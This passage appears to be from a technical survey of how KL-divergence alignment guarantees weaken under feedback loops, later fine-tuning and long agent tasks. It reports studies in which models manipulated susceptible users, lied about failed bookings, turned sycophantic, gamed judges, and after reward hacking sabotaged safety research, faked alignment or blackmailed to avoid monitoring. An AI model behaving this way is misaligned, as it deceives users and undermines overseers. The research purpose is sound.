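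Performative optimality isn't always what people want either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin that becomes more biased toward heads when a forecast favors heads. With one choice of their parameters, a forecast of 77% heads is stable because the coin then lands heads 77% of the time. If the forecast is 90%, the coin lands heads only 80% of the time, but the average squared error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. By the same standard, a recommender system could do well by making its users more predictable.

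This also affects the regret bounds from the previous section, which assumed that feedback equals a fixed true reward plus noise. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero converges to performative stability, however the model affects the data. So an algorithm can have low regret and still converge to a poor stable point.

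### Training on selected outputs

Users can also shape a model by choosing among its outputs. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images per request, and the one a user enlarges may end up in a later training set. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this as a loop. The current model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the user's reward for it, and the next model trains on the picks.

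If the model trains only on picks, the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that the first model could produce, so reward no longer varies and any diversity that depended on lower-reward outputs is lost. When K is very large, t rounds give the same result as one RLHF run with β = 1/t. The same accumulation occurs when developers reset the reference every round, although here nobody trains a reward model or runs reinforcement learning.

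Mixing in original data can stop the accumulation. Suppose each round uses λ parts selected data to one part original data, and the first model matches the original data. If λ(K − 1) < 1, then after any number of rounds:

KL from the original data ≤ −ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

This is because one round of selection can multiply an output's probability by at most K. If no output is more than M times as common as in the original data, then after the next round none is more than (1 + λKM)/(1 + λ) times as common. Starting from M = 1, this ratio never exceeds 1/(1 − λ(K − 1)). With four candidates, this bound requires selected data to make up less than a quarter of the total. If it makes up a seventh, no output ever becomes more than twice as common, the KL divergence stays below 0.7 nats, and the chi-squared divergence stays at or below 1.

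Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They selected images that a classifier labeled confidently, whatever the class. Training on selected images alone made the class proportions increasingly unequal. When selected images made up a third of the training data and original data the rest, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of original data did not defend against malicious selection by users.

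*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also models changing preferences, which shift toward the model's average output after each round. If the model trains only on selected data, any type of output that starts with a large enough advantage comes to dominate, and users come to prefer it. The model and users converge to the same outcome from any starting point if training includes enough original data.

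The theorem requires almost all of the data to be original. If users are only moderately selective (τ = 1 in the paper's notation), at least 99.7% must be original. At the selectivity used in the experiments, fewer than one example in ten billion can be a selected one. Yet in the CIFAR-10 tests, 90% original data kept the classes nearly equal for 20 rounds. Without original data, airplanes went from about 10% of images to over 95% when simulated users initially preferred them, and cats came to dominate when users preferred cats. Preferences in these runs moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output each round, so the shift came mostly from selection. Wei and colleagues found similar lock-in when they varied how fast preferences moved.

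### Models as judges

The judge may also be a language model, or even the model in training. Suppose a model scores each answer by its own log probability, and developers optimize exactly with β = 1 and reset the reference each round. Each round then squares the odds between any two answers. An answer that starts at 60% against a single rival rises to 69%, 84% and then 96% over three rounds. This makes the model more reliable if the answer is correct, but if it is wrong, the correct answer falls from 40% to 4%, so the model's growing confidence is not evidence either way.

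Training can exploit a judge's weakness even when the judge is separate from the model being trained. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes tests of four biases planted in a judge, including a preference for answers that contain self-praise. When the judge favored self-praise, its scores kept climbing on both datasets, while scores without the bias fell or leveled off. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced no exploitation, possibly because the model rarely showed the favored behavior to begin with. Because the judge was separate, these tests don't show what happens when a model also learns to judge from its own inflated scores.

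### Feedback from users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small safety-trained model, on several rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In therapy conversations, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behavior, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In another setting, it learned to play down the risks of harmful actions because users who tried them had a good experience at first and gave better ratings.

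An average over all prompts can hide such targeting. If a model gives 2% of users a response that used to occur once in 20,000 responses, the KL divergence for those users is 9.9 nats, but the overall average is 0.2 nats. A bound on average reward can therefore hold while a small group suffers serious harm.

Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training. Mixing in safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved scores on these tests but barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In a booking task, the filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings but led it to talk users out of booking instead. Similar behavior appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The results depend on simulated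 users, whose feedback was unrealistic in some settings.

A few months later, a milder problem reached real users through an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

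Offline tests and trials with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead because users liked the model. The trials used the same kinds of signals as the new reward, including thumbs ratings, so they were a poor check on its errors. OpenAI has since said it will block launches over such behavior even when user trials look good. The episode shows that user feedback can mislead both training and testing, but not that the model changed users' preferences, because ratings that already favored agreeable answers would be enough to explain what happened.

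### Which preferences count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) what an AI system should optimize when it can change the person who evaluates it. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but after the first exposure he rates each further one at +100. Over ten steps, the ratings he gives at the time total +800, while the total under his original preferences is −1,000.

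Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make the later person miserable |
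| Natural shifts | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences considered correct | Somebody has to choose it |
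| Unambiguous desirability | All the preferences a person could come to have | May permit only inaction |

The initial reward fits single-run bounds most easily because it stays fixed, but using it would also hold people to views they have good reason to abandon. Retraining on new preferences doesn't necessarily fix this. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when developers first ask what he wants, he requests more of them, and he will probably do so again next time. The mathematics also can't settle which preferences deserve priority because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

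Planning further ahead can make the problem worse. Gauthier and colleagues show that a policy which accounts for its effect on the next reward model should avoid overrated outputs, because retraining will correct their scores. That argument assumes that labels reflect a fixed true reward. When the policy can change the labelers, planning ahead can make manipulation worthwhile. Influencing Bob lowers total reward by 100 at the first step, but the loss is recovered by the second and becomes a net gain by the third. A short horizon removes that incentive but not the incentive for clickbait, whose downsides come later.

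Unambiguous desirability comes closest to a guarantee that covers changing preferences. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction under every preference a person could come to have. In the flattery example, this rule would let the dial rise to 2 and no further, because at 3 the chatbot would be worse than it was at the start, judged by the users' original preferences.

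## Does the guarantee survive later fine-tuning on another objective?

A single-run bound applies to the policy that the run produced. If a company then fine-tunes that policy on its customer emails and deploys the result, the bound still holds for the old policy but doesn't limit how much the fine-tuning changed the policy's true reward.

Further rounds of RLHF optimize a new proxy for the same true reward, but supervised fine-tuning on customer emails only makes the example replies more likely, usually with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The training loss does not depend on whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

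### A penalty measured on the new prompts

Developers can keep a KL penalty toward the aligned policy during later training. But the usual penalty is an average over the new task's prompts, which can hide a large change on a few of them, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that targets 2% of its users. Suppose the average is K nats, and the prompts that matter for safety make up a share p of the data. The divergence is never negative on any prompt, so these prompts can contribute at most K to the average:

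p · (KL on those prompts) ≤ K

KL on those prompts ≤ K/p

An average of 5 nats therefore allows 5,000 nats on one prompt in a thousand. Raising the probability of a harmful answer on those prompts from one in a million to certainty takes 13.8 nats, which adds 0.014 nats to the average. If the new data contain no such prompts, p is zero and the penalty does not limit divergence on them.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) model later fine-tuning with a cap on the policy's average change across prompts. They use an average so that the policy can change a lot on the new task's prompts while staying close to the old policy overall. But the cap doesn't specify which prompts may change, so it permits equally large changes on safety prompts if they are rare.

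### What limits the loss on old prompts?

A theorem can limit the loss on an old task if developers measure the divergence on that task's prompts. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that:

loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(KL_old/2)

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. KL_old is the KL divergence between the old and new policies' distributions over whole responses to the old prompts, averaged over the old policy's responses rather than the new policy's. The inequality has the same form as the single-run bound for rewards within a fixed range. It becomes useless when KL_old reaches 2 nats, because the loss it permits is then B, the largest loss possible.

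Ordinary fine-tuning can easily exceed that. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model in 48 ways, and most moved it by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token (a token is a word or part of a word). If the divergence on the old prompts is similar, the total reaches 2 nats after 100 tokens at the low end of this range and after seven at the high end.

Divergence on the new task's prompts can stand in for KL_old only if the two sets of prompts are similar, as Luo and colleagues point out. A short calculation shows how similar. Suppose no prompt is more than M times as common in the old task as in the new data. Then KL_old is at most M times the divergence on the new data, KL_new, and:

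loss of reward on the old task ≤ B · √(M · KL_new/2)

For example, if a random sample of old prompts makes up 5% of the new data, M is at most 20. A divergence of 0.01 nats on the new data then limits the loss to 32% of the reward range. If the new data leave out some of the old prompts, M is infinite. A guarantee then needs a further assumption about how the network's shared weights link its behavior on the two tasks.

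In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) assume that the loss on the original safety data changes by at most L per unit of distance in the weights. Keeping the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model then limits the increase in that loss to L · ε. But L depends on the original data, so developers can't calculate it from the new task alone. Chen and colleagues also analyze training on substitute safety data alongside the new task, and find that this works better the more the substitute resembles the original data. Their experiments with Llama 2 were consistent with this, although the "safety" data in them were general instructions.

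*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The exact solution makes successful responses more likely. If safety and success are statistically independent at a given prompt, the share of safe responses there stays the same, but if they aren't, it can fall sharply. Suppose 90% of a model's responses are safe and each has an expected reward of 0.5 because it succeeds half the time, while the other 10% are unsafe and always earn a reward of 1. With β = 0.25, the exact solution raises the unsafe share to 45%. Cho and colleagues prove a general limit of √χ² on the drop in the safe share, but here that limit is 1.17, which permits any loss because a share can't fall by more than 1.

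The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact solution at every prompt. But the training objective gives no weight to prompts missing from the data, so it doesn't determine how the policy responds to them. Still, in the experiments, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were at least as safe on five sets of harmful prompts after training on math or code as they were before.

Some guarantees cover much smaller pieces of behavior. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) bounds the probability that fine-tuning brings a model close to forgetting a particular fact. The stricter bounds held in every condition, but one of them could certify only facts that met an extra requirement. Five predictions of forgetting that were more ambitious than these bounds failed on new data.

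### Lost refusals

Researchers first saw later fine-tuning weaken earlier training in models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened refusals, though less than malicious data did. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), in its review of earlier work, says that even a small amount of data can be enough. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a two-task experiment in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

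One explanation, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that has learned to open with a refusal may have learned little about what to do after a different opening.

So a small divergence can remove almost all refusals. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99.9% of the time, and fine-tuning reduces this to 1% without changing how the model continues after either opening. The divergence is 6.8 nats, all of it at the opening. Averaged over a 500-token response, that is 0.014 nats per token, which is below the range that Sabbaghi and colleagues usually saw.

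The 2024 paper proposes a fine-tuning loss that limits how much the early tokens can change. Developers can also extend the original safety training to later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as ordinary DPO. Average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This made the models more resistant to attacks that get past the opening of a response.

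### Emergent misalignment

Besides weakening refusals, fine-tuning can cause an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same emergent misalignment after training on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice did not cause emergent misalignment, but using reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers did.

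Lost safety training can't fully explain this, because Wang and colleagues saw about as much emergent misalignment after supervised fine-tuning in a version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training as in the one that had. Among the features (patterns in a network's internal activity) that became more active after the fine-tuning, they found one that corresponded to toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Changing a feature like this can affect a model's responses to many prompts unrelated to the training data.

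Researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalizes so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that measured rates of misalignment shift substantially when the same outputs are scored with a different judge or threshold. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varies across test questions. They tried several learning schedules, but none kept a model better aligned while it learned the narrow task equally well.

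### Learning to cheat on tests

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, can cause broad misalignment even if developers don't train on bad answers. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. A bound for the coding run would cover only coding prompts, so it wouldn't limit these behaviors.

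The most reliable remedy tested was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that describes cheating as acceptable. The model still learns to cheat, but the misbehavior doesn't spread.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that a correct solution would fail, and gave the model hints on how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored higher on an average of ten measures of misalignment, which included blackmailing someone to avoid monitoring and framing a colleague. With inoculation prompting, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

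Inoculation prompting requires control over the later training, which the original developer may not have. Jose and Stastny therefore tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models without this preparation, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So a model can express the intended belief and still not generalize from later training as that belief would suggest.

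The evidence on inoculation prompting is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. That is a good result if the instruction never reappears, but *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until a trigger appears in the context.

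### Forgetting and KL divergence

The prompt-share argument shows what could happen on old prompts. To measure what usually happens, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated skills. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could both teach the model the new task, but supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting, even though the reinforcement learning had no KL penalty.

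How far a fine-tuned model diverged from the original on the new task's prompts predicted how much it forgot. In a small image-classification network, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights moved. In the language models, it explained 71%. The best predictor averaged the divergence over the original model's responses, but the more usual average over the fine-tuned model's responses still explained 93% in the small network.

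Reinforcement learning moved the model less because it trains on the model's own responses. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning can keep the correct answers and discard the rest, which leaves A at 75% and B at 25%, a divergence of 0.92 nats from the original policy. This is the closest policy to the original that is always correct. Supervised training on examples that always give B can also make the model always correct, but moves it by 2.3 nats.

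Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing four training methods. The two that trained the model on its own responses caused less forgetting, whether or not they also trained it on wrong answers. In the small network, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so what the model learned to output mattered more than the algorithm.

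This pattern has been observed, but Shenfeld and colleagues say its mechanism is unknown. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but it found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. Sometimes a larger divergence came with less forgetting.

A harder test showed that models trained with reinforcement learning can lose a lot of accuracy on earlier tasks. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts. The table compares the model's average accuracy on the tasks right after training on each one with its average accuracy after training on all five.

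| Method | Right after each task | After all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, a related method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| Continual policy optimization | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The KL penalty helped somewhat here, but across three model sizes it consistently slowed learning and didn't reliably improve final accuracy. Luo and colleagues' method, continual policy optimization, instead discourages changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It kept divergence on old prompts much lower than GSPO did, without storing any old data. Protecting randomly chosen weights barely helped. The experiments measured skills, so they don't show whether the method also preserves safety training.

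### Protecting earlier training

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares ways to prevent broad misalignment while a customer fine-tunes a model. One of them, a KL penalty, used only the new task's data, so it guaranteed nothing about other prompts. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions after training on bad answers in one field.

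| Training data | No defense | KL penalty | Inoculation prompt | Persona vector | 5% selected safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 16.5% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 17.9% | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The KL penalty cut misalignment by more than 90% in every field, so limiting divergence on new prompts can be useful in practice. But the penalty sometimes blocked legitimate learning too. On arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the penalized model stayed at 0% to 1%. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Kaczér and colleagues also cite evidence that a short period of training without the penalty is enough to cause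 broad misalignment.

The persona vector method adds an "evil" pattern to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights don't need to shift in that direction. It worked well in supervised training but stopped the model from improving at math under reinforcement learning. The last method, which was the best defense overall, mixes ordinary instructions with good answers into the training data, selecting answers to which misaligned models assign especially low probability. Each figure comes from a single run scored by an automatic judge.

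Filtering the new task's data can also help. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that, over a series of fine-tuning tasks, attacks on a Llama 3.1 model succeeded 44.2% of the time with no defense, 43.6% with a KL penalty, and 18.3% when the researchers left out the examples with the largest gradients.

Sabbaghi and colleagues change the earlier training instead. Their method looks at every policy within a given KL divergence ρ of the current one, and maximizes the lowest average reward among them. For small ρ, this is roughly:

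average reward − √(2ρ · variance of the reward)

For example, suppose one policy earns 0.9 for every response, while another earns 1 for 95% of its responses and 0 for the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.95. But a later run that moves it by only 0.1 nats could make its zero-reward responses common enough to lower its average to 0.83. The first policy's average would stay at 0.9 because all its responses earn the same reward.

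A math model scored 73% on a standard benchmark before it was fine-tuned on code. Its math score then fell to 42.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning but only to 64.5% with the proposed method, and the coding scores were almost the same. The method also preserved more refusals after fine-tuning on general instructions or math. Its worst-case guarantee still depends on later developers staying within ρ on the original prompts, and nothing in the model forces them to.

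### How lasting are damage and repair?

Wang and colleagues fully suppressed emergent misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also describes nearly instant recovery at first, but attributes most of it to a difference in response length between the two datasets. After the researchers removed that difference, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A successful repair therefore doesn't protect a model from the next round of fine-tuning.

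Blocking a harmful pattern completely may have a longer-lasting effect than penalizing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) contrasts its result with earlier work, in which training got around a penalty on misaligned features during a second pass through the data. When the researchers instead blocked the relevant directions in the network completely, misalignment did not return during a second pass.

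Good behavior can also survive later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models whose pretraining data included positive discussions of AI remained more aligned than others after identical post-training, which included more than two million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews attempts to add such material between pretraining and post-training. In some experiments the benefits persisted through reinforcement learning, but in others they tended to disappear when developers trained the model to reason.

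## How does a divergence limit behave over a long task?

Even if nobody fine-tunes a model again, a single-run bound can become useless when the model starts working on long tasks, because a divergence limit that is tight for each token can be very loose for the whole task. A chatbot's reply may run to a few hundred tokens, while an agent that repairs software can produce a hundred thousand before anyone checks the result.

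### Adding up the steps

A trajectory is the full record of a task, including everything the agent observes and does. Its probability is a product with one factor for each action, which depends on the policy, and one for each observation, which depends on the environment. If two policies face the same environment, the observation factors cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum, which gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

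KL(whole task) = E[Σₜ KL(π(·|hₜ) ‖ π₀(·|hₜ))]

Here hₜ is everything the agent has seen and done before it acts at step t, and the average is over the new policy's own trajectories.

Suppose a policy diverges from its reference by an average of 0.001 nats per token. The total is 0.5 nats for a 500-token reply and 100 nats for a 100,000-token task. If the proxy gives one final score, and its error has sub-Gaussian scale s, the KL bound allows the average error to rise by s for the reply and by 14s for the task. For rewards within a fixed range, the bound becomes useless at 2 nats, which the policy reaches after 2,000 tokens. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster. For small, evenly spread changes, 0.001 nats corresponds to a chi-squared divergence of about 0.002, and 100,000 independent steps of that size give a total of nearly 10⁸⁷.

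As with the lost refusals, a small average divergence per token can hide a large change at one point. If the reference policy would delete a company's backups in one task out of a billion, an agent that always deletes them but otherwise behaves like the reference has a total divergence of 20.7 nats. That averages 0.0002 nats per token over 100,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about total divergence rather than divergence per token.

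Length matters less when the stakes are spread evenly over the task. Suppose the score is an average over T steps, and the proxy's errors at different steps are independent under the reference, each with scale s. The errors partly cancel, so their average has scale s/√T. The square root of the total divergence grows with √T, which exactly offsets this reduction. At 0.001 nats per step, the average error can rise by at most 0.045s, however long the task is. Long tasks weaken the bound most when the whole score depends on one final result or irreversible action.

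A KL penalty can also limit total divergence. If training gives one final score between 0 and R_max and penalizes total divergence with strength β, the earlier one-round limit of R_max/β nats holds for a task of any length. But if the agent collects rewards throughout the task, the possible total reward grows with length, so it can offset the penalty for a larger divergence.

### Divergence in trained agents

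Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared small Qwen3 models before and after reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks. In a test on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with a limit of 50 turns, the trained agent's actions were only slightly less likely under the original model than the original model's own actions. The average negative log-probability was 12.20 nats for the trained agent's actions and 10.25 for the original model's.

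Whole trajectories differed far more. For each trajectory, Zhu and colleagues added up the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the original model's. Among successful runs, the total reached about 228 nats for the trained agent and 26 for the original.

Estimating KL divergence would require averaging over all the trained agent's runs, including its failures, so neither number is an estimate of it. The action and trajectory figures also aren't directly comparable, because only the trajectory totals include the models' reasoning. This log ratio can't be positive when averaged over all runs drawn from the original model's own distribution. The positive figure of 26 nats probably comes from keeping only successful runs, perhaps together with sampling settings that favored likely tokens.

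Differences in run length don't explain the gap. When Zhu and colleagues paired runs of similar length on the same tasks, the gap was still 186 nats on Terminal-Bench and 806 nats on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark. If the KL divergence over all runs is even roughly this large, a bound for rewards within a fixed range would permit any loss.

Yet the trained agents usually did better when they had enough turns. In a coding test with up to ten turns, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts from 56.8% to 66.5%. With a quarter of the turns, the trained model did worse than the original (31.5% against 42.8%).

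One reason is that training mainly improved recovery from mistakes, which takes extra turns. Given the same situation in the coding tasks, the trained 4-billion-parameter model chose a better next action than the original only 46.8% of the time. After a deliberately introduced error, it did so 67.3% of the time. Learning to recover is less useful when a mistake can't be undone. Because recovery takes extra turns, good results at one task length are also weak evidence about results at another. Varying the number of turns during training raised the larger model's short-task result to 45.5% and kept its full-length result at 66.8%.

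### Small changes and distant states

A small change in each action can gradually take an agent into situations that the reference policy almost never reaches. Suppose an agent moves up or down by one at each step. The reference policy moves up half the time, and the new policy moves up 52% of the time, a divergence of only 0.0008 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the reference is usually within 200 of its starting point, while the new policy is 400 above it on average. The reference ends at least that high in about one run in 30,000, so a proxy checked on the reference's behavior has hardly been checked in the situations the new policy reaches.

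In the simulated insulin controller that Laidlaw and colleagues studied, training produced a policy that tended to give slightly less insulin. Its choices at each step stayed close to the base policy's, but the patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. The divergence between occupancy measures captures this shift.

Limiting total trajectory divergence also gives some protection, because the distribution of states at any moment can't diverge by more than the trajectories leading up to it. In the example of the moving agent, both divergences are 8 nats after 10,000 steps. But the trajectory total can greatly overstate the change in the agent's state. If someone returns the agent to its starting point every 100 steps, its position never diverges from the reference's by more than 0.08 nats, although the trajectory total keeps growing. Occupancy divergence would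 stay small in this case, which is appropriate if only the agent's position matters.

The advantage of penalizing occupancy rather than actions varied between experiments. In a pandemic simulation, where the policy set the level of lockdown, the base policy had a true reward of −12.26. The best action penalty barely changed this (−12.20), while the best occupancy penalty raised it to −10.24. In the traffic simulation, where rewards are given in thousands, the action penalty raised the base policy's reward from −2.28 to −1.29, and the occupancy penalty raised it to −1.15.

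An action penalty is easier to calculate, because it needs only the two policies' probabilities and no extra network to estimate the divergence.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer alternative to maximizing a flawed objective. It is the clearest example of how a limit on each choice can multiply over a task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the idea in a 2015 announcement, *New paper*. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution over actions, such as what a person might do. It ranks these actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities.

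No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm from anything the proxy ignores is also at most 1/q times as large. With q = 0.1, the limit is ten times. If there are no ties at the cutoff, the KL divergence is ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected proxy reward.

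If an agent quantilizes each of T choices separately, a sequence of choices can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely. Suppose a careful trader makes a particular risky trade on one day in ten, and the market crashes only if the trader makes it ten days in a row. If each day's choice is independent, the chance of a crash over ten days is one in ten billion. If the proxy ranks the risky trade first, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes that trade every day. The crash is then certain, and its probability has risen by the maximum factor of 10¹⁰.

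The damage is much smaller if the losses only add up. If each risky trade loses $1,000 and never causes a crash, the expected loss over ten days rises from $1,000 to $10,000, still a tenfold increase. The extreme increases happen when harm depends on a combination of choices. Gentler selection doesn't prevent them on a long task, because even picking from the best 90% of actions at each of 100 steps can multiply the probability of a sequence by about 38,000.

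One remedy is to quantilize whole plans, as Carey (2019) does in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* by treating an entire policy as a single action. A limit of ten then covers the complete task, and the probability of the crash can't exceed one in a billion. But the agent optimizes much less. To stay within the same limit while choosing day by day, it would have to pick from the best 79% of actions each day. Quantilizing whole plans also requires a way to score a plan before carrying it out.

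The guarantee also depends on what the proxy leaves out. Carey shows that if the proxy omits only penalties, and these average k over the demonstrations, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q. If the proxy could also omit benefits of any size, the guarantee no longer holds, because the quantilizer could lose an unlimited benefit by moving away from the demonstrations.

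Carey tested approximate quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game. People had demonstrated each task hundreds or thousands of times, and networks learned to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy on all three tasks. But they clearly beat ordinary imitation only on a hopping robot task with q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. The theory gave a guarantee only for the pinball game. Because the quantilizers were approximate, they could do worse than the theory predicts.

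*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* takes another approach to long tasks by treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty added to the reward at each step, which generalizes repeated choices with independent costs. Under that assumption, an efficient algorithm can find the best policy. Harm that comes from a combination of choices has to show up as a penalty in a particular state, so in the market crash example the state would need to include the number of risky trades so far.

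### When the reference is a learned imitator

A trusted distribution is rarely available for a complex task. Developers usually have only a model that imitates people, and keeping an agent close to that model doesn't guarantee that it stays close to human behavior, since KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues show that this can be a serious problem over a long task, even if the model is an ideal Bayesian learner.

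Their Theorem 1 concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The argument runs as follows:

1. The imitator considers every computer program that might describe how the people choose their actions. Each extra bit of length halves a program's initial weight, and programs gain weight when they predict the people's actions well.
2. Take any of these programs and an event that has never happened. Now write a modified version that behaves identically until the event, then switches to a policy with nearly the highest possible proxy reward. Suppose the modification adds Δ bits.
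3. The modified program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Both programs make the same predictions until the event, so no amount of data from before it can change this ratio.
4. The same argument works for every program the imitator considers. When the event happens, the imitator therefore gives the near-optimal policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight.
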